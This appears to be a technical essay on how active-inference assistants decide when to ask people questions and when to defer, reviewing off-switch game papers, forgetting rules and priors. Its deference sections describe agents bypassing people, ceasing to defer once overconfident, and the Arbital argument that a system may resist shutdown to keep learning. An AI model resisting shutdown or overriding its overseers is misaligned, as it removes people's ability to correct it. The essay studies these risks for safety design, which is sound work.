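A gate that tracked how well past predictions turned out would measure accuracy directly. The agent's behavior when the gate is closed would also matter. In this game, the agent falls back on another guess about its partner. An assistant could ask the person instead, which the players here can't do.

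### Allowing for wrong answers

Wakayama and Ahmed (2023), in *Observation-Augmented Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits for Robotic Exploration with Uncertain Semantic Data*, address misjudged answers more directly. They simulate a robotic lander searching an icy moon for the site richest in a particular mineral. The lander examines one site at a time with its own sensor, and every few steps it also receives a message, sometimes wrong, from scientists on Earth about what they see in its data.

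For each message, the robot works out the probability that it is valid:

$$P(\text{valid})=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\Lambda}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\Lambda+\varepsilon/F}$$

Here ε is the assumed error rate, F is the number of possible messages, and Λ is the probability that the robot's current belief gave to this message. The formula treats a wrong message as a random pick from the F possibilities. The robot then mixes a belief that accepts the message as correct with one that ignores it, in proportion to that probability.

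They tested this with five sites, four mineral categories and error rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, in 100 runs of 100 steps each. At all three rates, robots that judged each message missed out on less reward than both robots that believed every message and robots that received none. So even messages that were wrong more often than right helped, provided the robot allowed for the errors. The paper shows the amounts only as curves.

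This is encouraging, but the robot needs at least a rough idea of the error rate. The simulated mistakes were also random, whereas a polite person's mistakes all point the same way. Another problem is that the formula makes the robot trust unexpected messages less. With four possible messages and an error rate of 0.2, it gives a message it expected with probability 0.5 an 89% chance of being valid, but a message it expected with probability 0.02 only a 24% chance. This is sensible if the robot's belief is sound, but an overconfident, wrong belief makes it discount the messages that would correct that belief.

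Even robots that handled errors well could still commit too early. In a longer comparison of 1,000 steps, the active-inference robots started out ahead of robots using Thompson sampling, which picks options by drawing at random from the current belief. But many got stuck on an inferior site, and on average they fell behind. Wakayama and Ahmed suspect the cause is the prior preference, which biases the robot's model towards the outcomes it is meant to find.

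The lander never decides whether to ask, because the messages arrive on a fixed schedule. For an agent that does decide, allowing for errors also lowers the value of a question. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the person's valid replies are always right while the rest are random. With an error rate of 0.6, the person is then right 70% of the time. An assistant that knows this never asks at a penalty of 0.1, even though the lander did better with such messages than without them.

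## What early certainty does to deference

An agent defers when it leaves a decision to a person or lets the person stop it. This goes further than asking what the person wants, since an agent can ask and then ignore the answer. Researchers usually study deference in a simple game about an off switch, where the agent defers only because it is unsure what the person wants. If it becomes certain too early, it also stops deferring too early.

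### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot has one possible action in mind and moves first. It can

- act at once, which bypasses the person and gives them utility U;
- switch itself off, which gives them 0;
- defer, which means proposing the action and waiting while the person either allows it (utility U) or switches the robot off (utility 0).

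The person knows U, but the robot only has a belief about it. A rational person allows the action if U is at least 0, so deferring always secures the better of U and 0. A robot that decides alone has to go by its average estimate of U. The gain from deferring is therefore

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. So even a robot that is almost sure of its plan should defer if the person is rational and deferring is free.

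The person's decision also has to depend on U. If the robot modelled the off switch as a random event, like a lightning strike, deferring would give it a mixture of U and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two.

If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain is $\sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma)-\mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The table gives the results for a mean of 1.

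| Standard deviation | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

Reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.25 makes the gain from deferring about 46,000 times smaller. If the time each proposal takes counts as a loss of 0.01 for the person, the robot defers at a standard deviation of 1 but acts alone at 0.5 or 0.25.

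An agent that samples its policies may fail to defer even when deferring carries no penalty. Suppose it chooses between deferring and acting with a softmax over utilities measured in nats. At a standard deviation of 1, it defers 52% of the time when policy precision is 1, and it needs a precision of about 55 to defer 99% of the time. At a standard deviation of 0.25, it still defers only about half the time at a precision of 100, because the two options score almost equally. The guarantee for nearly certain robots therefore depends on their always choosing the better option, however slight its advantage.

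### When the agent understates its uncertainty

A robot with a standard deviation of 0.25 may be right to act without deferring. If its evidence justifies that figure, the action will be harmful about three times in 100,000, and a proposal with a penalty of 0.01 would waste the person's time. But if the evidence only justifies a standard deviation of 1, the action will be harmful 16% of the time. Deferring would then be worth 0.083, well above the penalty, so by its own rule the robot should have deferred.

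Dirichlet counts can cause an error of this size. In the earlier example, the scheduling assistant started with counts of 3 for mornings and 1 for afternoons, and a hundred silent days raised them to 78 and 26 without any new evidence. Suppose it is considering fixing all the person's meetings in the morning for a year. This is worth 2θ − 1, where θ is the share of days on which the person wants mornings, so the value ranges from −1 if they never do to 1 if they always do. At counts of 3 and 1, letting the person decide has an expected gain of 0.031. After the silent days, the assistant estimates the gain at less than a hundred-millionth, so even a tiny penalty for asking would stop it from deferring.

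Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct. In their calculations, though, the agent is most useful when its standard deviation matches the one that correct Bayesian updating would give. Exaggerating its uncertainty beyond that makes it defer more but serve the person less well, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

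These results are theorems and calculations about agents that maximise expected utility, so applying them to active inference is an extrapolation. A literature search found no published experiment that varies policy precision or Dirichlet counts in an active-inference agent that learns a person's wishes, though one may exist.

### Novelty ignores the stakes

The gain from deferring grows with the stakes. If U is a hundred times larger in every case, so is Δ. Novelty depends only on the counts, so it is the same for a lunch order as for an irreversible choice. (This follows from the formulas.)

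Suppose two assistants have the same counts for how often a person wants some option. One is deciding whether to place a standing lunch order, which is worth 2θ − 1 nats as before. The other is deciding whether to sign a contract the person can't cancel, which is worth a hundred times as much. Either can let the person decide instead, at a penalty of 0.1 nats.

| Counts | Novelty of one answer | Gain from deferring, lunch order | Gain from deferring, contract |
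|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.104 | 0.031 | 3.1 |
| 13 and 5 | 0.027 | 0.002 | 0.22 |

If the assistants decided by novelty alone, both would ask at counts of 3 and 1, and neither would ask at 13 and 5. Based on the gain from deferring, the lunch assistant should never ask, while the contract assistant should ask in both cases. Relying on novelty therefore makes the lunch assistant ask a question that isn't worth the interruption, and makes the contract assistant stop asking while a serious mistake is still possible.

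Novelty can also keep an agent asking questions whose answers can't affect any decision. If the only free meeting room is available in the mornings, the assistant will book a morning whatever the person prefers. The first question about the share of days on which they prefer mornings still has a novelty of 0.193 nats.

Expected free energy as a whole accounts for the stakes through its term for preferred outcomes. An agent that plans beyond the person's answer can therefore consider the contract it would avoid signing, so the problem arises in agents that don't plan that far ahead.

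Novelty has the advantage of fading much more slowly than the gain from deferring when the average estimate clearly favours acting. Cutting a standard deviation to a quarter takes about sixteen times the total count, which reduces novelty by a factor of about sixteen, whereas the gain in the first table fell by a factor of 46,000. Novelty can therefore keep an agent asking long after the agent estimates that deferring is no longer worthwhile.

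But curiosity only gives the agent a reason to listen, so Da Costa and colleagues' naturally curious assistant could ask about a request, learn from the answer, and still decide for itself what to do.

### When the person makes mistakes

An agent that refuses to defer isn't always at fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

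They model a fallible adult as someone who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. For normal beliefs, the gain from deferring becomes

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, and π′ is its slope. A correction means that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The gain is larger when the robot is less certain and when the person's decisions respond more strongly to the value of the action. It is smaller when the robot strongly favours one option and expects the person to overrule it often.

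Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief and any pattern of human error. They reduce the decision to five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when it is good and when it is bad, and the chance that the person judges correctly in each case. It follows that deferring beats acting if

$$q\,L>\varepsilon\,B$$

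Here L is the action's probability-weighted harm and B is its probability-weighted benefit. The person stops a harmful action with probability q and wrongly blocks a good one with probability ε.

Suppose the person is equally likely to err in both cases. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the robot defers if it estimates that the person errs less than 7.1% of the time. At a standard deviation of 0.25, that threshold falls to about two errors per million decisions. A nearly certain agent will therefore almost never defer to a real person, even if asking carries no penalty.

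If a person politely approves every proposal, q and ε are both zero. Deferring then gains nothing, so the agent won't defer if asking has any downside. An agent that overestimates how often people err will also stop deferring too early, even if its belief about their wishes is sound.

### Listening without obeying

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value in that range equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, while deferring to Alice has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. But her answer might be misleading, because she is lying, deceiving herself, or speaking over a noisy line. If the chance of that is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking.

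At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing Alice's answer and then deciding freely is worth 40, the same as not hearing it, because Rob would book the hotel even if she said no. The theorem that free information never makes a rational agent worse off still holds, but it applies only to listening, and deferring also takes away Rob's option of overruling her.

An active-inference agent would give asking some extra value for the information it provides. At the 2% error rate, Alice's answer provides 0.26 nats of information about whether she wants the hotel, but deferring yields 0.32 fewer units of utility than booking. If a unit of utility were worth less than about 0.8 nats, and booking taught the agent nothing, the agent would do better to defer. But if it could hear her answer without having to obey it, it would gain the same information whether or not it deferred, and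 would lose its reason to defer. Building an agent that asks more questions may therefore do little to make it defer unless it has to obey the answers.

Neth also argues that some agents may not value free information. An agent may avoid evidence that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to the worst case or isn't sure it will update its beliefs correctly. Active-inference agents often update only approximately, as with fractional counts, but this would discourage them from asking only if their model included the possibility of a bad update.

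In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a person wants while acting on their behalf. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave, examines three assumptions behind the game's original result: that the game happens once, that the person is rational and that feedback is free. It shows that minor changes to these assumptions can produce agents that don't defer. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, examines whether agents still defer when there are several of them, since waiting for approval puts an agent at a disadvantage if another might act first.

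### What the agent has to be uncertain about

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, make learning part of the game. The person first sends the robot a set of choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. From these, the robot uses a Gaussian process to estimate a utility function and measure the uncertainty of that estimate. It then decides whether to try a new recipe, keep the old one or let the person choose.

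Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty about the utility function never does best by deferring to a person who makes random errors. Uncertainty is necessary but may not be sufficient, since the robot also has to be uncertain enough to outweigh the person's errors. If messages carry a penalty, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person. The researchers therefore advise against estimating people's utilities with models that give a single answer and no measure of uncertainty.

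They note that the result depends on whether the robot is still uncertain, and would hold even if its belief were wrong. A robot that is certain of the wrong wish therefore stops deferring, just like one that has learned the right wish. A probabilistic model doesn't solve this by itself, because its estimate of uncertainty can be far too low, as it was after the silent days.

Later that year, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the same three authors consider options that a person can't compare. Someone forced to choose between them may pick at random and choose differently when asked again. The robot interprets this as irrational, which weakens its reason to defer. They conclude that robots must be able to represent incomplete preferences, where neither option is better but the two aren't equal.

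In version B of the scheduling example, the assistant would likewise mistake the lack of a settled preference for unreliable answers. Allowing "I can't say" as an answer would help, but only if the assistant's model includes a state for having no settled preference.

### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that an assistant may bypass even a perfectly rational person.

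In their example, an assistant writes code to delete some files on a computer. The code is equally likely to be for the old or the new version of the operating system, and the computer is equally likely to run either. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the person knows which version the computer runs.

| Computer runs | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
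| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a person with the new version should approve and a person with the old version should refuse, because new code would crash their computer. The average payoff is 1, but the person with the old version also refuses old code that would have worked. The best arrangement is for the assistant to run old code without asking and ask only about new code, which raises the average to 1.75.

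The assistant in this example has correct beliefs and is unsure whether the code will work, so it isn't overconfident. It bypasses the person because it knows something they don't. Making the agent less certain about a person's wishes would therefore not guarantee deference.

Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks about both types of code when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the full number, the assistant runs one type without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

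Communication can solve the problem if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed. The person then knows at least as much as the assistant, so there is a best arrangement in which the assistant always defers. Limited communication can instead reduce deference. For the scheduling assistant, this suggests showing the person any clashes or deadlines it knows about along with the proposed time.

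Bypassing the person in these games maximises a payoff that both sides share, but Garber and colleagues argue that this payoff may not capture everything the person cares about. The person might, for instance, object to the assistant running code without permission even when the result is good on average.

### Does deference have to end?

So far, the agent has stopped deferring because it was overconfident, because the person made mistakes or because the agent and the person knew different things. A more general objection is that deference based on uncertainty must end even if the agent learns well. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, makes this argument in its article *Problem of fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)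 to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, where the off-switch game originated.

Suppose an AI system considers two accounts of what people want equally likely. In this made-up example, acting on a compromise between them would be worth 40 whichever is true. If people switched the system off and pursued their own aims, the result would be worth 60, so switching it off is better than having it act on the compromise.

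But the system may also be able to prevent the shutdown, observe people until it knows which account is true, and then act on it. If that is worth 90, the system prefers it to being switched off. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. Arbital adds that a system that foresees this may resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. It only needs to know that staying on will let it find out which account is true.

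Expected free energy could make this worse. Switching the agent off ends its observations and loses any information they might have brought, so an agent that plans far enough ahead would count that loss against shutdown. (This is an inference from the formula.) The agent's curiosity would give it a reason to ask the person questions, but also a reason to prevent the person from switching it off.

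One reply is that an agent that has correctly learned what people want does no harm by acting on it. Arbital largely accepts this, but says that nobody knows how to write a starting belief, or prior, that would reliably lead to the right conclusion. If the prior leaves out the true wish, further learning can't help, and the agent will explain away even the person's attempt to stop it. Premature certainty leads to the same outcome sooner, and can do so even if the prior gave the true wish a reasonable probability.

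Another reply is that a person may know more about the world than the agent does, even when the agent knows exactly what that person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot could choose a disastrous plan because it lacks an important fact. An assistant that knows someone likes mornings may not know that they have a doctor's appointment on Tuesday. An agent that expects to keep missing such facts has a lasting reason to defer.

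People's wishes also change, so an agent may never finish learning them. For everyday assistants, I think this is a good answer to the claim that deference must end, provided the agent's model allows for such changes.

### Deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty

Some researchers conclude that deference needs a separate basis. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey argues that a system should accept human redirection even if its code contains errors. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Carey's work, contrasts requiring one small, verified module to work correctly with requiring the whole prior and reward function to do so. The first requirement is much easier to check.

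*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes five separate utilities in strict order of priority: deference, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, avoiding large side effects, and doing the task. No gain on the task can then justify a loss of deference. The paper proves that such an agent defers in a single round of a partially observable off-switch game. For longer interactions, it proves a bound on the probability of a safety violation, even when the agent's learned utilities and planning are imperfect.

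In their December paper, Benavoli and colleagues likewise give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. The person's preference depends on the instruction. If they say "shut down", they prefer that the robot shut down, and no amount of useful work makes up for disobeying.

Adding a finite penalty for disobedience to expected free energy wouldn't secure this priority, because a large enough benefit could still outweigh the penalty. Giving disobedience zero probability in the preference distribution would make the penalty infinite. But if the agent's model gives every policy even a small chance of ending in disobedience, every policy then scores infinitely badly and the agent can't rank them. (This too is an inference from the formula.) The agent would instead have to compare policies on obedience first and use expected free energy only to choose among those that pass. A shutdown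 instruction would then keep its priority however certain the agent had become about the person's wishes, as long as the agent recognised it as a shutdown instruction.

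## Forgetting, discounted evidence and priors over the total count

Dirichlet counts grow and never shrink because the agent's model assumes that parameters, unlike hidden states, do not change over time (Friston et al., 2016). Under that assumption, an answer from three years ago is as informative as one from yesterday. A designer who doubts this, or doubts that each answer deserves a full count, can change the update rule.

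### Forgetting at a constant rate

The simplest change pulls every count a fraction ω of the way back to its starting value at each step, and then adds the new answer:

$$a_{\text{new}}=(1-\omega)\,a+\omega\,a_0+x$$

Here $a_0$ is the starting count, and x is 1 for the answer the person gave and 0 otherwise. If the person gives no answer, x is 0 for every count and the counts only shrink.

An assistant that hears one answer a day gains one count a day and loses a fraction ω of its excess over the starting total. The gain and loss balance when the excess reaches 1/ω. With ω = 0.05 and one starting count on each side, the total settles near 22. Novelty then stays at about 0.02 nats, whereas with ordinary counting it would fall towards zero.

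Suppose a question carries a penalty of 0.1 nats and the person always says "mornings". The assistant asks on the first three days, just as it would without forgetting, and then stops. Its counts shrink while it is silent, and on the tenth day novelty is above 0.1 again, so it asks. After that it asks every eighth day.

This is useful if the person's routine changes. In the earlier example, an assistant had heard a hundred answers, 90% of them "mornings", when the person switched to wanting afternoons on 90% of days. Ordinary counting needed about another hundred answers to bring the estimate back to 50%. With ω = 0.05 and an answer at every step, it takes about 14. As the counts fade, the assistant also regains a reason to let the person decide. For the standing lunch order, the expected gain from doing so was 0.002 nats at counts of 13 and 5, and it rises to 0.25 nats once the counts are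 back at 1 and 1.

If the person's wishes never change, though, the questions are a nuisance. The assistant asks one every eighth day, or about 46 a year, and hardly learns from them, because its estimate for mornings keeps swinging between 76% and 80% even if the person has given only that answer for a decade. With a lower penalty of 0.02 nats and mixed answers, novelty settles just above the penalty, so the assistant asks every day. It would stop only if the forgetting rate were below about 0.043. The designer therefore has to choose the rate and the penalty together.

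Forgetting also fails to make the agent ask again if the agent counts its own guesses as evidence. The assistant that added its current belief to the counts on silent days gained one count each time. With ω = 0.05, its total would climb to about 22 and stay there, and at a penalty of 0.1 it would never ask again. The counts must change only through decay on days when the agent learns nothing.

### Forgetting rates in simulations and in people

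*Locus Coeruleus tracking of prediction errors optimises cognitive flexibility* (Sales, Friston and colleagues, 2019) tested fast and slow forgetting in an active-inference agent. The agent looked for a reward in one of three arms. One arm gave a reward 90% of the time and the others 10%, and the best arm changed every 15 or every 50 trials. After each trial, every count lost a fraction 1/α of its excess over 1, so an agent with α = 2 kept about two trials' worth of experience and one with α = 32 kept about 32.

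Over 50 runs of 150 trials, the fast forgetter collected more reward when the good arm moved every 15 trials, and the slow forgetter collected more when the arm moved every 50. Both had obvious faults, as the fast one often changed strategy after a single failure and the slow one went back to the same arm after many failures.

Sales and colleagues then made the rate depend on surprise, measured by how far a new observation shifts the agent's beliefs about where it has been and where it is going. They link these shifts to noradrenaline release in the brain. Large shifts lowered α towards 2, and small ones let it rise to 32. This agent matched or beat the better fixed rate in both conditions, and it clearly beat both rates when the arm moved at random intervals. In a second task, the agent learned over 750 trials which of two cues signalled an available reward, and then the cues swapped meanings.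 Only the agent with the flexible rate returned to its best performance within the 300 trials shown.

For an assistant, surprise-driven forgetting has a weakness that these tasks couldn't expose, because the simulated agent learned on every trial whether it had been rewarded. If an assistant has stopped asking and its user politely accepts badly timed meetings, it sees nothing surprising, so (by inference from the rule) its counts would fade only at the slow rate. Forgetting at a constant rate doesn't depend on surprise.

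The values that the counts fall back to matter. Pancham (2021), in *Discrete state-space active inference in nonstationary environments*, put an agent in a small grid where a wind pushed it off course and changed direction every 16 trials. Forgetting at a constant rate of 0.1 pulled the counts towards zero instead of their starting values. On a nine-cell grid, this made no significant difference to the number of steps the agent needed to reach its goal. On a sixteen-cell grid, the median rose from 9 steps to 11, and the agent did slightly worse even without wind.

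Pancham traces the loss to moves the agent rarely makes. Their counts decay almost to zero, and then one observation dominates the estimate, much as one answer did for the assistant that started with counts of 1/64. He doubts that any other constant rate would help, but he tried only one, and the problem he describes arises because the counts have no lower limit. A second method kept the starting counts and added only the last eight trials. The agent then reached the goal 475 times on the smaller grid instead of 383, but did not improve significantly on the larger grid. His agent had no novelty term, so these experiments show how forgetting affects an agent's accuracy but not its curiosity.

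The right rate also depends on how much there is to learn. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on the competition between striatal learning systems* reports that keeping 98% of each count per step, a setting borrowed from earlier work, made its complex Playroom task impossible to learn, because the counts usually fell back to the prior before new experience arrived. With 99.99%, the agent could learn the task, but after long training it ignored almost anything new. An assistant has the same problem if it tracks many wishes. If it asks about 50 subjects in turn, one a day, with ω = 0.05, it never holds more than about 1.1 answers' worth of counts on any of them.

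There is some evidence that people forget in the way that would revive asking. In the task studied in *Active inference and the two-step task*, participants made two choices per trial, and the chance that each final option would pay off drifted over time. The paper fitted several learning rules to four sets of choices, from 278 people in all. Rules in which counts for an untried option stayed fixed did poorly in every dataset. People seem to lose confidence in what they haven't checked recently, even when nothing has contradicted it. (For options that people did try, the datasets disagreed about whether counts decay.)

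### Counting an answer as less than one

Forgetting deals with old answers. If new answers are dependent, or the designer doubts the model of how people answer, the update can add a count η smaller than one. This is the same as raising the likelihood to the power η before applying Bayes' rule:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\theta)\propto p(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)^{\eta}$$

Statisticians call this tempered or generalised Bayesian updating. If answers are independent and the person's real share is fixed, the estimate still converges on that share for any fixed η above zero, because the discounted tally keeps growing while the starting counts stay the same. However, it needs 1/η times as many answers. General theorems extend similar results to other models, and some cover models that are wrong. In those cases, with a small enough η and under suitable conditions, the belief settles near whichever available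 hypothesis best predicts the data.

However, the hypothesis that best predicts the answers can still be false. In an earlier example, the assistant assumed that the person always wanted mornings or always wanted afternoons, when they wanted mornings on 60% of days. After a hundred answers, its odds on "always mornings" were 23 million to one. With η = 0.25 they would be 69 to one. This error is much smaller, but at a penalty of 0.02 the assistant would ask about 64 questions on average instead of 13 and still end up 94% sure of a wish the person doesn't have.

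A constant discount overcounts dependent answers when there are many of them. Ten answers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, which suggests setting η to 0.18. But a hundred such answers are worth only 1.98, and at 0.18 each they would add 18 counts. The discount therefore has to grow with the number of answers that share a cause. For instance, the designer could limit the assistant to adding two counts in total for everything it hears in one week.

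Discounting can also make the agent ask fewer questions, depending on how it computes novelty. Suppose the assistant starts with one count on each side, adds half a count per answer (η = 0.5) and faces a penalty of 0.1 for asking. If it puts its current counts into the usual formula, the first question has a novelty of 0.193 nats, and it asks five times when every answer is "mornings", compared with three times without the discount. If it calculates how far its belief will move when it adds half a count, the first question has a novelty of only 0.072 nats, which is below the penalty, so it never asks. For large counts, this second method multiplies novelty by roughly η².

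The low value is sensible when the discount reflects dependence between answers, because another answer in the same week would add little information. If the designer added the discount because they doubted the model and wanted the agent to keep checking, the low value is a mistake and the usual formula is better.

### A fixed starting count is a guess about entropy

All these rules still leave the designer to pick the starting counts. The choice has a less visible effect, which Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*, worked out for distributions with many outcomes. If each of K outcomes starts with a count of β, the entropy that the agent expects before seeing any data is

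$$\mathbb{E}[H]=\psi(K\beta+1)-\psi(\beta+1)$$

The entropy of a person's wishes measures how unpredictable those wishes are from day to day. The next table gives its expected value and standard deviation, in nats, for the three priors used throughout. With two outcomes, entropy ranges from 0 to 0.693.

| Starting count on each side | Expected entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
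| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.691 | 0.0035 |

All three priors give the same 50% estimate for tomorrow and differ only in the predictability they assign to the person. This difference affects asking because the novelty formula subtracts expected entropy. A designer who sets the starting count therefore also sets the agent's initial curiosity.

A prior count of 1 per outcome leaves a good deal open when there are two outcomes, but not when there are many. Suppose the assistant can choose among 40 hourly slots in a week and starts with one count for each, which looks like the most neutral prior possible. It expects the person's choices to have an entropy of 3.28 nats, with a standard deviation of only 0.08. In effect, before asking anything, it is nearly certain that the person spreads their meetings about as widely as someone who uses 27 slots equally. A person who only ever wants one of two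 slots has an entropy of at most 0.69 nats, far below what the assistant expects.

The data take a long time to correct this, because the prior dominates until there are many samples per outcome. Nemenman and colleagues drew samples from a distribution over 1,000 outcomes and estimated its entropy with the right β and with two wrong ones. The wrong priors gave estimates that were "very certain but nonetheless incorrect". *Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation* (2022) describes the same bias persisting at large sample sizes. Standard "objective" priors also have this problem. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) notes that Jeffreys' prior, which puts a count of ½ on each outcome, is highly informative about entropy, and finds the same difficulty in priors for an unlimited number of outcomes.

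### Letting the answers choose the count

Nemenman and colleagues propose a hyperprior over β as a remedy. The agent mixes Dirichlet distributions with many different starting counts, weighted so that every level of entropy is about equally likely before any data arrive. The data then shift the weights. In their tests with 1,000 possible outcomes, the error in the entropy estimate fell to about 10% after as few as 30 samples. They warn that there is less reason to expect equally good estimates of the individual probabilities, which an assistant also needs.

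A mixture of two priors is enough to see how this works. Let the scheduling assistant give equal weight to a "fixed habit" prior, with counts of 1/64 on each side, and an "even split" prior, with counts of 100. After each answer it does two things:

1. It adds one to the matching count in both priors.
2. It multiplies each prior's weight by the probability that prior gave to the answer, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

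The first answer doesn't change the weights, because both priors gave it a probability of one half. The second answer does, because after one "mornings" the habit prior gives another "mornings" a probability of 98.5% and the even-split prior gives it 50.2%. If the person says "mornings" again, the odds on a habit rise to about two to one. If they say "afternoons", the odds on an even split become 33 to one.

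Here is the novelty of the next question, in nats, when every answer so far has been "mornings".

| Answers so far | Fixed habit alone | Even split alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.668 | 0.0025 | 0.335 |
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.0025 | 0.211 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.0025 | 0.215 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.0024 | 0.095 |

At a penalty of 0.1, the assistant asks one question with the habit prior alone, none with the even-split prior alone, and five with the mixture. Under either prior alone, the assistant assumes a particular kind of person, so only the mixture gives it a reason to find out which kind it is dealing with.

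The mixture can fail when none of its components fits the person. Someone who wants mornings on 80% of days fits neither of these two, and there is a 32% chance that their first two answers will disagree. If they do, the assistant concludes that the person is evenly split, values the next question at 0.008 nats and stops asking, even at a penalty of 0.02. Adding a third component with counts of 1 raises that value to 0.048 nats, so the assistant would keep asking. A designer would want a range of counts, ideally weighted by records of how much people vary. The entropy results come from statistics, and there seems to be no published test of such a hyperprior in an active-inference agent.

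### A hidden state for change

A mixture over counts still treats the person's share as constant over time. Forgetting allows for change, but it discards old answers at the same rate whether or not anything has happened. The designer can instead add a hidden state to the model for whether the person's routine has changed since the assistant last knew it. If it has, the old counts no longer apply and the assistant starts again from its prior.

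The assistant that has heard a hundred answers, 90% of them "mornings", has counts of 91 and 11. It asks once a week and assumes a 2% chance each week that the routine has changed, or about one change a year. If the person then says "afternoons", the probability of a change rises to 9%. A second "afternoons" raises it to 39% and a third to about 80%, by which point the assistant's estimate for mornings has dropped to about 35%. With constant forgetting at 0.05 per answer, the estimate would fall below half only after 12 such answers in a row, and with ordinary counting only after more than 80.

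At a penalty of 0.02, a single contrary answer would also start the assistant asking again. Before the first "afternoons", the next question is worth 0.018 nats, counting what it would reveal about both the change and the share. Afterwards it is worth 0.079 nats. If the model had no change state, the question would be worth 0.005 nats both times.

This assistant also starts asking again after a period of silence, because the chance of an unnoticed change grows each week. At a penalty of 0.1, it would ask again after ten quiet weeks. An assistant that had settled into constant forgetting at 0.05 a week would wait more than 40 weeks.

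This kind of reset avoids a problem with the frozen-lake agent described earlier, which recovered quickly only because its designers had given it both possible layouts. Pancham similarly objects that when a model uses a list of possible worlds, someone has to write the list by hand. An assistant that falls back on its prior doesn't need to know the new routine in advance, but it loses everything it had learned, including what the change didn't affect.

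Keeping the "changed" and "unchanged" possibilities apart takes memory, since the change could have come before any of the recent answers. *Active inference and the two-step task* describes a rule, due to Liakoni and co-authors, that uses less memory by merging them into one set of counts after every answer. The rule removes more of the excess counts when the answer is more probable under the prior relative to the present belief. With the numbers above, "mornings" would remove about 1% of the excess counts and "afternoons" about 9%. But merging loses the pattern in a run of answers. By my arithmetic, it would take 33 "afternoons" in a row to bring the estimate below half, compared with three when the assistant keeps the possibilities separate.

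When wishes drift gradually, steady forgetting models them more accurately than a reset. Rewards drifted in the two-step paper's task, so the paper used plain surprise at each outcome instead of the comparison with the prior, and added constant decay as an option.

Researchers who model human learning disagree about how complex a model this requires. A common choice is the hierarchical Gaussian filter, which adds a further level of beliefs about how fast the world is changing. *Forget-me-some* suggests that people's responses in its task changed too readily for such a model, and proposes a simple observer whose past experience fades. *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection* proposes an intermediate model, which estimates from past stability how likely its belief is to hold at the next step and uses that estimate to decide how far to return to a fixed prior. The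 paper reports that this model outperformed the hierarchical filter, which it criticises for letting the original prior lose its influence, so that long experience can easily mislead it. An assistant that has received agreeable answers for years would face the same risk, and returning towards a fixed prior could lead it to start asking again.

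## Precision settings, curiosity weights and stopping rules

Forgetting and hyperpriors over the counts change what the agent believes. A designer can instead change only how the agent acts on its beliefs, by making its choices more random, giving information more weight in the score, or replacing its stopping rule.

### Low precision buys random questions

Lowering policy precision, γ, makes an agent ask more often when its scores favour acting, but does not affect the quality of its questions.

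Suppose the scheduling assistant in version B can choose among ten questions, each with a penalty of 0.1 nats. One, about the time of day, is worth 0.193 nats. The other nine would provide no new information, so they are worth nothing. At γ = 1, the assistant asks a question 90% of the time but asks the informative one only 11% of the time. At γ = 100, it asks the informative one 99.99% of the time.

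Low precision also adds about as many unneeded questions as needed ones. At γ = 1, the assistant that assumes an error rate of one in fifty asks its second question, which it needs, 49% of the time. The assistant with the correct error rate asks its third question, which it doesn't need, also 49% of the time.

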